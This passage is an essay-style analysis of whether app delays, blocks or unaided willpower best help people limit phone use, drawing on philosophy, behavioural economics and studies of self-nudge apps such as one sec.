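Friction can also replace a lapse with a struggle to resist. On an ordinary evening, the delay stops the student from scrolling at all. He gains 6 in considered value but loses 5 to strain, so he is better off by only 1, even though his usage report would show complete success. A second student, for whom the feed has a pull of 5, already works without any tool. If the same delay reduces that pull by the same amount, to 2, his strain drops from 5 to 2 and he is better off by 3, although his usage report doesn't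 change. Measuring only minutes would therefore show a benefit to the first student but miss the larger benefit to the second.

A delay can even do harm while improving the usage report. Suppose the wait is simply tedious, taking 3 off the considered value of scrolling and leaving the pull at 8. Scrolling then scores 1 + 8 = 9, so the first student works, but with a strain of 8. His evening is worth 2, whereas without the delay he would have given in and it would have been worth 4. Defenders of friction have to count this strain, which a fall in the number of times people open an app doesn't measure.

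The case for a delay is strongest when the student opens the feed out of habit and hardly wants it. Once he notices what he is doing, the pull of the feed might drop to 1. An ordinary evening with the delay is then worth 9, almost as much as with a block, and the delay is better than the block if he needs the feed more than one evening in eleven.

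## The case for leaving people to resist by themselves

On Wednesday the woman put her phone down after thirty minutes. She was autonomous in both senses, because nothing would have stopped her from watching longer and she did what she had resolved to do on Sunday. A hard block would have got her to bed at the same time, but she would have stopped because of the block rather than by her own choice that evening. Some people think this difference matters, and that someone whose software removes every temptation misses something she can get only by resisting temptations herself.

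She could miss out on an achievement, the exercise of her willpower, a reason to trust herself, or a chance to improve her character. Each possible loss supports a separate argument. Most of the philosophers and economists who made these arguments were not writing about app blockers, and some of what they say favours blocking.

### Difficulty and achievement

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process by which a person competently brings about some product. A process is difficult if it takes the person doing it a lot of effort, so the same act can be an achievement for one person and not for another. Bradford thinks difficulty helps make achievements valuable in themselves, because effort exercises the will and exercising the will is part of human excellence.

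If stopping on Wednesday took the woman enough effort, it counts as a small achievement. With a block, the result is the same, but she does hardly anything that night to make it happen.

One problem with applying this argument to phones is that effort is limited. A student who spends his evening resisting the feed has less energy for his essay, which is also difficult and matters more to him. Blocking the feed removes the achievement of resisting it, but makes the better achievement of writing the essay more likely.

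Another problem with the argument from achievement is that she could easily have avoided the difficulty, though that alone doesn't make overcoming it worthless. Bernard Suits pointed out in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people who play games accept obstacles they don't need. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole. But the golfer wants the obstacle, while the woman wants to sleep. The argument therefore gives her a reason to leave the app open if she enjoys testing herself against it, but a much weaker one if she finds it a nuisance.

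### Keeping a resolution

Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) explains what she was doing when she resisted. Holton distinguishes weakness of will from acting against one's better judgement. On his account, a resolution is an intention formed partly to withstand later inclinations against it, and she is weak-willed if she revises it too readily. Temptation often works by changing her judgement. By ten o'clock, another half-hour of clips may seem sensible as well as attractive, so asking herself what would be best does not protect her. She keeps the resolution by refusing to reconsider it, which takes effort.

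Holton's account explains Wednesday better than Elster's definition of preference does. It also casts doubt on some friction, such as a notice with an option to ignore her limit, which leads her to reconsider when her judgement is least reliable. A reminder of her resolution that doesn't require a new decision would fit Holton's account better.

But Holton mainly argues that willpower exists and that using it can be rational. He compares it to a muscle, which suggests that people should use it sparingly as well as train it. This does not show that keeping a resolution by willpower is better than keeping it with a passcode that a friend holds. Refusing to reconsider a resolution can also be a mistake, for instance when her sister's message is urgent.

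### Learning to trust oneself

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, give a more practical reason to resist. People don't know exactly how strong their will is, and they can't accurately remember how a past craving felt, so they judge themselves by what they did. Someone who gives in tonight therefore expects to give in tomorrow and may not bother to resist.

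Suppose that, on reflection, the woman values watching all evening without trying to stop at 1, trying to stop but giving up at 3, and succeeding at 6, which is 10 minus 4 for the craving. Because she has present bias, the craving feels like 8 when it comes. That outweighs the 7 she would gain by holding out instead of giving up (10 minus 3), so she gives up. A stronger-willed person, to whom the same craving feels like 5, holds out.

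Now add a second evening. At its start, the immediate pleasure of watching is also magnified, so its value of 1 feels like 4. She will try to stop only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that she is strong-willed, because 6 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ = 4. A lapse on the first evening would convince her that she is weak-willed, so she would not try on the second and would get 1 instead of 3. If she starts out fairly confident that she is strong-willed, avoiding that loss of 2 raises the value of holding out on the first evening from 7 to 9. This is more than the craving of 8, so she holds out.

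With these invented numbers, the possible loss deters her only if she expects to remember a lapse more than half the time. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why keeping a record of one's behaviour helps with self-control. A usage report can thus strengthen her resolve without restricting anything, provided she doesn't explain away the bad days.

In the model, a restraint can also do harm. Suppose it forces her to stop on the first evening, leaves the craving as strong as before, and is gone by the second. The table gives the average total value of the two evenings.

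| Chance she gives herself of being strong-willed | Free on both evenings | Forced to stop on the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 in 4 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

If a user puts the odds that she has strong self-control at one in twenty, she would never try to resist, so the restraint gives her one good evening that she would not have had. At one in four, she needs encouragement before she will try again, which she can get from succeeding by herself but not from being restrained. At one in two, she would have held out anyway. Bénabou and Tirole find more generally that outside controls help people with low self-confidence, harm those in the middle and make no difference to those with plenty.

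The harm depends heavily on the craving. If a block hides the app so well that she doesn't crave it, the first evening is worth 10 instead of 6, and the middle row becomes 7.4 against 11. She also loses nothing on the second evening if the block is still there. The argument therefore applies best to temporary restraints that leave people wanting what they can't have, such as a parent's limits on a teenager who will soon have his own phone. Bénabou and Tirole quote the psychiatrist George Ainslie's view that children restrained largely by parental pressure grow up to use fewer internal controls.

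They also describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) on whether people treat one choice as a precedent for the next. The participants had all preferred a smaller sum of money at once to a larger one six days later. When they learned that they would face the same choice four more times and could choose freely each time, 33% switched to the larger sum. The share was 46% when the experimenters suggested that the present choice was the best sign of later ones, though the difference was not significant. When participants had to make one binding choice for all five occasions, 84% took the larger, later sums.

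Personal rules can also be as rigid as any blocker. If the woman can't tell afterwards whether she broke her rule for a good reason or made up an excuse, she may decide to allow no exceptions. She might then leave her sister's message unread because opening the app would feel like a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole call a rule compulsive when it makes people resist even though giving in would be better, and compare this to the behaviour of misers and workaholics. They find such rules more likely when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to check.

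Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. In experiments by Kivetz and Simonson (2002), which Bénabou and Tirole cite, about a quarter of participants chose a treat such as a massage or a gourmet meal as a possible prize over cash of equal or greater value. They said they would have spent the cash on necessities such as rent.

### Temperance and continence

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the continent person, who has strong appetites for the wrong things but masters them, from the temperate person, who doesn't have those appetites. Both would put the phone down at half past ten, but only the continent person would have to struggle to do it. Aristotle ranks the temperate person higher and does not count continence as a full virtue.

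On Aristotle's account, the woman's strain on Wednesday is a sign that her character could be better, which is awkward for anyone who admires resistance as such. But a block doesn't make her temperate either. On Tuesday she still wanted the clips at ten o'clock, and a block would only have kept her from getting them. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives 10 both to a student who feels no pull from the feed and to one who feels a strong pull but has blocked it, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

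Aristotle's account of how people become temperate is more favourable to resisting. He thought they acquire the virtue through practice, which includes abstaining from pleasures. If he is right, the woman may need to pass through continence to reach temperance, and a permanent block could keep her from starting. Experiments would have to test whether practice has this effect. Aristotle also thought that laws and upbringing should train people's habits before they could understand the reasons, so he would not have objected in principle to outside restraints during the training.

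In *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot considers whether a man deserves more credit for not stealing when he finds it hard. If it is hard because he is poor and nobody would catch him, his restraint shows more virtue. If it is hard because he is inclined to steal, the difficulty shows that his honesty is incomplete. Someone trying to resist a short-video app faces both kinds of difficulty. Her circumstances make it hard, because engineers trained the app's recommender to hold people's attention, and so does her own readiness to trade sleep for clips. She may deserve some credit for resisting an unusually well-designed temptation, but that is hardly a reason to leave it in place.

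Modern psychology also describes something like the temperate person. *Scientific American* reports an experiment in which participants listed four things they might do with a free hour and rated each as mainly enjoyable or mainly meaningful. They were then paid to spend an hour at home however they liked. Those who scored high on self-control chose activities they found meaningful, such as exercise or chores, without having to use willpower. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, 2026) relates this kind of self-control to the situational strategies that Duckworth and colleagues favour. If good self-control usually works this way, how often people successfully resist temptation is a poor measure of it.

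### Who gets the credit

Other people nonetheless give more credit to willpower. The psychologists Ariella Kristal and Julian Zlatev ran seven main studies on how people judge someone who uses a commitment strategy. The studies had more than 2,800 participants in the United States, according to Neuroscience News' *Those Who Use Willpower Deemed More Trustworthy*. In most of them, participants read about hypothetical people with the same goal. For instance, one person relied on willpower to avoid junk food or alcohol, while another paid $5 for every slip. In another scenario, one person used willpower to stay off distracting sites such as Facebook, and the other used an app.

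The first study used a trust game, in which a participant hands money to a partner who may or may not return some of it. The choice of partner therefore shows whom the participant trusts. *We Have Better Ways to Break Habits Than Willpower* reports that 69% of participants chose the partner who had relied on willpower and 31% the one who had chosen a commitment strategy. Later studies found the same preference in four areas of life, especially for trust in a person's integrity. They also found that people were trusted less for choosing a commitment strategy rather than for using one, and that observers took the choice as a sign of past failures.

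In two of the experiments, participants trusted people who used commitment strategies less, even though they recognised that the strategies worked better. They were judging what the choice revealed about a person, not whether she would be better off relying on willpower. That judgement may be mistaken because, as Zlatev argued, someone who plans ahead may care more about the goal and have more self-control than someone who waits until the last minute. Gennara, Peetz and Milyavskaya (2023), in *When more is less*, found a similar prejudice in four experiments, where participants rated people who used strategies as having less self-control than people who used willpower alone.

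Being trusted less is a disadvantage, and it gives the woman a reason to keep quiet about her blocker. In Kristal and Zlatev's last study, people chose commitment strategies more often in private than in public. Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, found the reverse, perhaps because a public commitment can also signal determination. How much a blocker harms her standing with other people therefore probably depends on what they take it to mean. None of these experiments tested whether an evening of resisting is better for the woman than an evening without temptation.

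Praising willpower may do harm. *Essays on Precommitment* (Kristal, 2022) reports two field experiments with 4,459 participants in which stressing the importance of willpower crowded out more effective strategies, such as precommitment. For example, a woman who is told that strong people don't need blockers may delete hers and then watch videos until midnight.

### Putting a value on resistance

Suppose the student also gains k for each unit of strain he overcomes, where k roughly represents achievement, self-respect or moral growth. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured k. When the feed has a pull of 3, he works and bears a strain of 3, so the evening is worth 7 + 3k with the feed open and 10 with it blocked. The temptation is worth keeping only if k is more than 1, meaning that overcoming a unit of strain does him more good than bearing it does him harm.

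| k | Open feed, pull of 3 | Open feed, pull of 5 | Open feed, pull of 8 | Feed blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 4 | 10 |

The table assumes that the reward comes afterwards and doesn't affect his choice, so he still gives in when the pull is 8 and earns no reward. Looking forward to the reward would help him hold out. With k at 0.5, he would resist a pull of 8 and the evening would be worth 6 instead of 4, but he would still do better with a block.

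If k is above 1, the student should want the feed to become more tempting, up to the point where he would give in. At a k of 1.5, for example, he does better with a pull of 5 than with a pull of 3. Few people who praise self-control would accept that conclusion. They could avoid it by treating the reward for holding out as a fixed amount. But the reward would then have to exceed 3 to justify keeping the milder temptation and 5 to justify keeping the stronger one, so the harder a temptation is to resist, the better the reason to remove it.

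Lapses also matter. Suppose k is 1.5 and the pull is usually 3 but rises to 8 on one evening in five. The open feed is then worth 11.5 on four evenings and 4 on the fifth, so its average is 10, the same as the block. If the bad evenings come more often than that, he is better off with the block, even though he gains a lot from every success.

In some economic models, a person can benefit from options she turns down, but those options are not always temptations. *Perfectionism and Choice* (Kopylov 2012) describes people who want to keep virtuous options open even though they persistently fail to use them, such as someone who pays for a gym and never goes. She values the chance to exercise, not the sofa she might have resisted. For the student, this supports keeping the essay within reach on a night when he will scroll anyway, but not keeping the feed within reach when he will work. Kopylov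 also allows for people who react the opposite way and avoid important tasks because they fear judging themselves badly.

In Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec's model of self-signalling, which Bénabou and Tirole discuss, a person can take pleasure in what she learns about herself from her own choice, so resisting the feed can be rewarding because it is good news about her. But it is good news only if she might have failed, and failure would have been bad news. If she interprets both outcomes correctly, her opinion of herself doesn't change on average. She also learns less from each success as she comes to know herself better. After a hundred evenings of stopping on time, she learns little from one more, although stopping may be just as hard.

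## The case for trusting the choice made in the moment

People who favour blocks, pauses or willpower disagree about how the woman should stop after thirty minutes, but they mostly assume that she should stop. Suppose her employer cancels her early shift on Friday. At ten on Thursday night she has used up her half-hour, but she isn't tired and is enjoying herself. She could not have known any of this when she set the limit on Sunday. A fourth view is that her Sunday decision has no standing authority over her on Thursday, when she knows more about that evening. On this view, it is legitimate for her to decide to keep watching, and a ten-second wait penalises her for that choice.

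### Whether Sunday outranks Thursday

The economist Robert Sugden developed a general version of this view in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. He argues that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, even if her preferences change with the setting. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he compares this to choosing a pension at thirty. A saver can tell that a larger pension is better without knowing whether at seventy she will want to go on a cruise or leave money to stray dogs. Similarly, the woman has a reason on Sunday to keep Thursday evening open without knowing how she will want to spend it.

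Sugden's argument in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* relies on what he calls the responsible agent, a person who regards the preferences she will act on later as her own, even if she can't predict them or would now like them to be different. She leaves later decisions to her future self. She may still think hard when the time comes to choose, or try to develop better habits beforehand, but she has no wish to restrict her future options. In Sugden's formal analysis, the chance to restrict them has no value.

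If the choice in the moment is the right measure, a block can make the student worse off. When the feed's pull is 8, scrolling scores 12 that evening and working scores 10, so by this measure the block leaves him worse off by 2. Gul and Pesendorfer judge the block by what he would choose in advance, and count it as a gain of 6.

One objection is that the woman has present bias on Thursday, which is a reason to give Sunday's plan some priority without assuming that it comes from a truer self. On Sugden's account, the tired woman on Friday is the same continuing person and is responsible for her own late night. That answer is reasonable for one late night but less convincing for a hundred, because she never decides on all of them at once.

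### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Economists often try to work out what people really prefer by reconstructing what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". They argue that it imagines an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, without explaining how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. The same criticism could apply to someone who defends blocks by saying they help the woman do what she really prefers.

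Their example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes but makes no errors and has perfect self-control. If SuperReasoner's reasons don't settle whether the pleasure of cake outweighs the health benefits of fruit, he makes no mistake by taking whichever the display inclines him towards. Correcting Joe's errors might therefore reveal no hidden preference for either. The woman's reasons may likewise not settle whether thirty minutes of clips is better than sixty. A tool that holds her to thirty would then enforce one of two answers she gave in different settings.

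Infante and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Even choices made a week ahead were therefore influenced by how people felt when they made them. The woman's limit may likewise reflect how she felt on Sunday, though the experiment doesn't show that her choice on Thursday is any better.

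The critique has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing have probably made a mistake. A similar mistake on a phone would be thinking twenty minutes had passed when fifty had. A visible clock would correct that without restraining anyone.

### How often people disown what they choose

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that they use this phrase in two senses. Sometimes they mean the judgement a person would make if she reasoned perfectly, and sometimes her own recognition that she is acting against her better judgement. Only the second sense supports the claim that she wants help.

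Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests, who immediately thanked him. Sugden accepts that these guests wanted the restraint, but he doubts that such cases are common. He imagines asking a woman named Jane why she usually eats cake despite knowing the medical advice. She might admit that she can't resist it. But she might also say that she will eat better when she is older, that her friends eat just as much sugar, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. If she gives the last answer, she sees breaking a resolution as spontaneity, so an observer can't claim that she wanted someone to stop her.

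Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues (2021), in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, surveyed people online about conflicts between enjoyment and health. Participants favoured spontaneity about as often, and as strongly, as self-control. Most agreed both that sticking to long-term plans was important and that occasional small enjoyments did no harm. The sample was not representative and the survey was not about phones, so the results are only weak evidence of what users of blockers think.

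Grubiak and colleagues also cite a study by Delaney and Lades (2017), in which 142 people reconstructed the previous day and reported 2,059 desires. About 69% of these desires conflicted with a goal, and people didn't try to resist 44% of the conflicting ones. Grubiak and colleagues conclude that acting against a goal is not the same as failing at self-control. But people who don't try to resist may not approve of what they are doing. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, for instance, someone who expects to fail doesn't bother to try.

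When people in the study did try to resist, they failed 35% of the time, most often when tempted to put off a task or use social media. Sugden's scepticism may therefore be least justified for the apps people block most. He has since conceded that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people recognise their own self-control problems.

### What a delay costs people who meant to open the app

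In the editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler used "sludge" for designs that make wise decisions harder. He told the news site Quartz (*Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*) that sludge combines friction with bad intentions. A delay the woman sets for herself has no bad intention behind it. But *Sludge and transaction costs* (2021) notes another early definition, excessive or unjustified friction, which is closer to how Sunstein uses the term. By that definition, a well-meant delay can also be sludge.

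Someone who opens an app forty times a day and waits ten seconds each time spends about forty hours a year waiting. Suppose the delay makes her give up half the openings that would have been lapses. For the delay to benefit her overall, avoiding a lapse has to be worth more than twenty waits if one opening in ten would have been a lapse, but only about three if seven in ten would have been.

A delay before an app opens could help a student who mostly scrolls but annoy a shopkeeper who uses the same app to answer customers. People with good reasons to open an app face most of the delays, because they keep coming back, while someone who opened it out of habit may stop trying. But people with strong cravings also keep coming back, so a user's willingness to wait doesn't prove that she had a good reason.

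Restrictions can also provoke resentment. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm argued that when people feel that a freedom they thought they had is threatened, they want to restore it, and the threatened option becomes more attractive. Mazis, Settle and Leslie found an example in 1973, after Miami banned phosphate detergents. Shoppers there rated those detergents more highly than shoppers in Tampa did, who could still buy them.

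If a delay has this effect on the student, the feed's pull might rise from 3 to 5. He would still work, but the extra strain would reduce the value of his evening from 7 to 5. If the pull rose to 7, he would scroll, and the evening would be worth 4. The delay would then have caused the lapse it was meant to prevent. Resentment is probably weaker when he has set the delay himself, though he may still feel it when the delay gets in his way. This objection depends on how people react, whereas Sugden's argument would hold even if nobody minded the restriction.

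### When a choice may be set aside

The standard economic approach to judging policies, as Bernheim and Taubinsky describe it, assumes that people always choose what is best for them and that trivial differences in presentation don't affect their choices. Behavioural economists doubt both assumptions, but they needn't disregard choices altogether. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose proposal Sugden discusses, set aside a choice only if the person misunderstood her options or their consequences. They then count one option as better for her than another if, in the remaining choices, she never chooses the second when the first is available.

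Suppose the woman understands her options equally well on both days. On Sunday she chooses to stop at the limit, and on Thursday she chooses to continue, so by this test neither stopping nor continuing is better for her. If she kept watching only because the app hid the time, her Thursday choice doesn't count and stopping is better. But continuing is better if she set the limit only because she wrongly expected an early shift on Friday, since then her Sunday choice doesn't count. The test allows for mistakes in either choice without assuming that the later one is mistaken.

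Sugden thinks that even this test can find mistakes where there are none. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, people valued the same investment twice, once when it was described by its final payout and once when it was described by its rate of return. When someone who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. Usage reports raise the same problem. Half an hour a night is about 180 hours a year, and the woman might be content with the first figure but dismayed by the second. Never having done the multiplication doesn't alone show which of her reactions is right.

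Followers of Frankfurt reply that if the woman keeps watching while wishing that her desire to sleep would win, trusting her choice doesn't respect her will. Sugden rejects this account of autonomy. He takes autonomy to be a person's sense of being in control of her actions, whether or not she endorses them at some higher level. *Taking psychology seriously* argues that his approach still falls short on psychology, because having more opportunities is not enough to support that sense of control.

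Sugden's treatment of the cashew nuts nevertheless resembles Frankfurt's view, since the guests were eating while wishing they weren't. In a master's thesis, Lever (2021) argues that Sugden identifies self-control problems the same way Frankfurt does, and that this is inconsistent with an agent who accepts all her later preferences. Sugden can partly answer this by treating such problems as exceptions. He accepts that some people want outside constraints, for instance against impulses to consume addictive products, and that wanting them isn't always irresponsible.

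### What the view forbids and permits

When the woman set her limit on Sunday, she was also making a choice in the moment. Anyone who respects her choice on Thursday because it is hers has the same reason to respect the earlier one. The economist Christian Schubert objected in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that Sugden's standard assumes people will reject every kind of self-constraint. If she can remove the limit, both choices can be respected, because the limit she set on Sunday brings up the notice at ten on Thursday and she then decides what to do.

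A hard block can't accommodate both choices. Sugden's reply to Schubert is mainly about whether public policy should enforce self-imposed restraints, and doesn't condemn people who adopt them. He points out that if people can buy ways to bind themselves in a market, they will also be able to buy ways to escape. Someone who trusts the choice made in the moment would let the woman buy a blocker on Sunday and, on Thursday, a program that defeats it.

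This view most clearly rules out friction that nobody asked for. A company that adds a delay to everyone's feed can't justify it by anything the woman chose on either day. Nor can lawmakers who require a delay, though they may have other grounds, such as protecting children. The view also rules out a tool that automatically tightens her limit after she has extended it several times, because such a tool treats every extension as an error.

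The view permits clocks, usage reports, reminders of Sunday's plan and any delay that the user has switched on and can easily switch off. Pause Point is harder to judge, because the user opts in but has to restart her phone to turn it off. The restart makes it harder to act on a change of mind, and she has agreed to that only if she knew about it when she opted in. A friend who holds her passcode would have to give it back when she asked, which would defeat most of the purpose of handing it over. A hard block is easiest to accept if she is still glad to have it at ten o'clock, as Thaler's guests were glad to lose the nuts.

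## Whether friction works by making people think or by being a nuisance

Even someone who trusts the choice made in the moment could welcome a ten-second pause if it made the woman think, because whatever she then decided would still be her own choice. The pause is harder to welcome if it keeps her out of the video app only because waiting is tedious, since the tedium discourages her whether or not she has a good reason to open the app.

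The two mechanisms stop a user from opening the app on different occasions. The wait stops her as a nuisance when she wants the app less than she dislikes waiting, and it stops her through reflection when she considers what she is about to do and would rather not do it. Suppose she reaches for the app four times. In the table's "price" column, the wait bothers her as much as losing 3 units of value, while in the "reflection" column it doesn't bother her but makes her think.

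| Why she reaches for the app | How much she wants it then | What it is worth on reflection | The wait as a price | The wait as a prompt to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, while the kettle boils | 1 | −1 | Gives up | Gives up |
| A craving for clips at ten at night | 6 | −4 | Opens it | Gives up |
| A recipe she saved there | 2 | 2 | Gives up | Opens it |
| A message from her sister | 8 | 8 | Opens it | Opens it |

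If friction works by being a nuisance, it may fail to stop a user from opening an app out of craving, yet keep her from opening it to find a recipe. If she opens the app twice whether friction annoys her or makes her think, a researcher who counted only openings couldn't tell which mechanism was at work.

### New users of one sec

Much of the evidence on pauses comes from one sec, the app that Grüning's dissertation examined. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 people for six weeks. Each participant chose which apps one sec would interrupt. On average, when one sec interrupted them, participants decided not to open the app 36% of the time. By the end of the six weeks, they were also trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first week. Actual openings fell by 57%. In surveys afterwards, participants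 reported spending less time in the apps and being more satisfied with their use of them.

For every 100 attempts to open an app in the first week, there were 63 at the end of the study. If people still turned back on 36% of those, about 40 led to an opening, a fall of about 60%, which is close to the reported 57%. (TIME reported the 57% as a fall in attempts, but it also includes attempts that people abandoned.) By this estimate, 37 openings were lost because people tried less often, and about 23 because they tried and then turned back. People can have reflected during the pause only in those 23 cases. In the other 37, they may have lost the habit or learned to avoid the wait that follows tapping the icon.

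The field study had no control group. Grüning and colleagues compared people with themselves over time, and one sec was already installed in the first week. The participants were new to the app, according to Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*. People tend to install such an app when their phone use is bothering them most, so some would probably have cut down anyway. New users may also have opened and closed their apps a few extra times to see what one sec did, which would have raised the first week's count. Riedel, one of the three authors, developed the app and so had an interest in the result.

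The missing control group matters more for the fall in attempts than for the share of attempts that people abandoned. Without one sec, few people would tap an icon and then leave before the app opened, so the interruption probably caused most of the 36% of attempts that were abandoned. But someone who turns back may try again five minutes later, so this figure doesn't show whether people stayed away for long.

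Such weaknesses are common in this field. In *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023) reviewed 62 papers from a June 2021 search, 37 of which evaluated a working tool. Their meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, found a small to medium effect on time spent. But nearly all the evaluations were short and lacked features such as control groups and follow-up measurements, so Monge Roffarello and De Russis doubt how far the promising results can be trusted. Few of the papers explained how a theory of behaviour led to the design they tested, so they are a poor guide to why a tool worked.

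Researchers have since run a randomised trial of another app, Wellspent, which lets users set a time limit for the apps that trouble them and fills the screen with a prompt when they reach it. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people who received the app spent less time on their most problematic social media apps than the control group did. Their confidence in their ability to regulate their use (self-efficacy) did not improve significantly. The trial provides stronger evidence that an interruption can reduce use than the one sec field study does, but it does not support the claim that interruptions build a skill people could rely on without the app.

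### Taking the pause apart

Grüning and colleagues also ran a preregistered online experiment in which 500 people could watch real viral clips from social media. It tested the three parts of one sec's interruption separately. The message asking people to deliberate didn't work. The wait reduced the number of clips they watched, and the option to dismiss a clip reduced it most. This experiment did have a control condition, and Haliburton and colleagues note that the three parts combined outperformed it.

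The failure of the message counts against the simplest version of the reflection account, in which people think because something tells them to. Questions are harder to ignore than messages and may work better. Haliburton and colleagues describe MindPhone, an app that asked people who had just unlocked their phones either why they were doing so or what they planned to do afterwards. The second question significantly reduced phone use. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports that over 14 days MindPhone also made people more aware of their use and reduced habitual use, especially among those who had reported more problems at the start. In an experiment by Lyngs and colleagues, asking people what they had come to Facebook for, and later reminding them of their answer, cut both their daily time on the site and their number of visits. The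 nuisance account can't easily explain why a reminder of someone's own purpose would help.

The effect of the wait is ambiguous because six seconds gives people time to think but also bores them. The wait may have weakened the temptation, but it could have worked without doing so.

The option to dismiss is the most interesting part because it is hardly a nuisance. The woman can always return to her phone's home screen, so a button that lets her leave gives her no new freedom. But it makes her choose whether to open the app, which would otherwise have opened when she tapped it. She may think before choosing. She may also do what Joe did in the cafeteria and take whichever option is in front of her, in which case the button has changed her behaviour without improving her judgement or inconveniencing her.

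The experiment may also have exaggerated the button's effect. People in an online study may have little interest in a particular clip, and some may skip it to finish sooner. People who open an app in daily life want something from it, so they may be less likely to turn back.

### What happens after the first weeks

If a pause mainly annoys people, they might get used to it and stop responding. Haliburton and colleagues looked at this in the logs of 1,039 people who already used one sec in everyday life. The logs covered 13.4 weeks on average and recorded 1.3 million attempts to open an app in total, more than 80% of them for social media, mostly Instagram. Users could set the wait from three to sixty seconds, but 90% used the default of six for at least one app. They abandoned 33% of attempts, close to the figure in the earlier field study.

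The number of attempts per day and the share that users abandoned both fell, steeply at first and then more slowly. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that people were opening apps more deliberately. In terms of the table, the idle openings had gone and the recipe and the sister's message remained, so users had less reason to turn back. Some of the 249 survey respondents described this change. One said they had often turned back at first, after tapping mindlessly, but now usually continued because they had something to do in the app.

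Another user explained the same pattern differently. After a couple of months, the wait was no longer annoying, and "it's just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". At about the same time, it became less effective at stopping this user, as one would expect if it had worked by being a nuisance. The logs don't show which of the two users was more typical, because they record what people did after the wait and not why.

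People can also make fewer attempts to open an app without using it less. Suppose a user first makes 20 attempts a day and abandons half of them, and later makes 12 and abandons one in six. She opens the app ten times a day in both periods. This does not seem to have happened overall, since *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app* summarises the log study as finding that people opened the apps less often and spent less time in them.

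However, the sample favours one sec, because Haliburton and colleagues recruited through a banner inside the app, which excluded anyone who had already deleted it. The later parts of the curves also rest on fewer people, those who had kept the app for many months, so Haliburton and colleagues discarded data beyond about 44 weeks. If the people who used their phones most had installed one sec most recently, the average number of attempts would appear to fall with time even if nobody had changed.

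About a quarter of users took at least one break from one sec, which Haliburton and colleagues defined as a gap of more than two days between interruptions. Breaks most often lasted about two days and were more likely to begin on a Friday. Attempts to open apps rose steeply just before a break. They were high again for a few hours after the break, then dropped. People also turned back more often in the first hours after returning than later.

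The definition of a break produces part of the rise by itself. A break starts at a person's last recorded attempt and ends at the next one, so the hours on either side of it always contain at least one attempt, while an ordinary hour may contain none. The rise could also reflect mounting irritation, with people who keep running into the wait switching it off for the weekend, but some of the breaks may be weekends when people left their phones alone.

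Weaker prompts seem to lose their effect sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes an experiment that used only the iPhone's own settings and let people opt out easily. Participants' old pattern of use began to return after a few days. Psychologists call this habituation, a fading response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who has habituated to a prompt hardly notices it, whereas someone annoyed by it notices it and looks for a way to turn it off. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, 252 of the 472 people who checked in daily with a self-control app had turned off its reminders about long sessions or set the threshold too high for one to appear.

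### Friction that grows as scrolling continues

Designers have looked for something between a prompt that people ignore and a lockout that they abandon. Haliburton and colleagues cite GoalKeeper, a tool that adapted how strictly it blocked the phone. Its developers found that light restrictions best balanced reducing use with being tolerable. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that lockouts reduce screen time but often leave people feeling less in control. In one workplace study it cites, blocking distractions helped people with low self-control to focus but stressed people with high self-control.

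Meinhardt and colleagues tested friction that starts gently and grows. For seven days, an app on participants' Android phones interrupted them after fifteen minutes of unbroken scrolling through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube. The app chose at random among three interruptions: a pop-up suggesting a break, which a single tap dismissed; a vibration that became stronger and more frequent; and black spots that gradually covered the video. The vibration and the spots both reached full strength after three and a half minutes. The analysis covered 104 people in the United States and Britain who had experienced all three interruptions.

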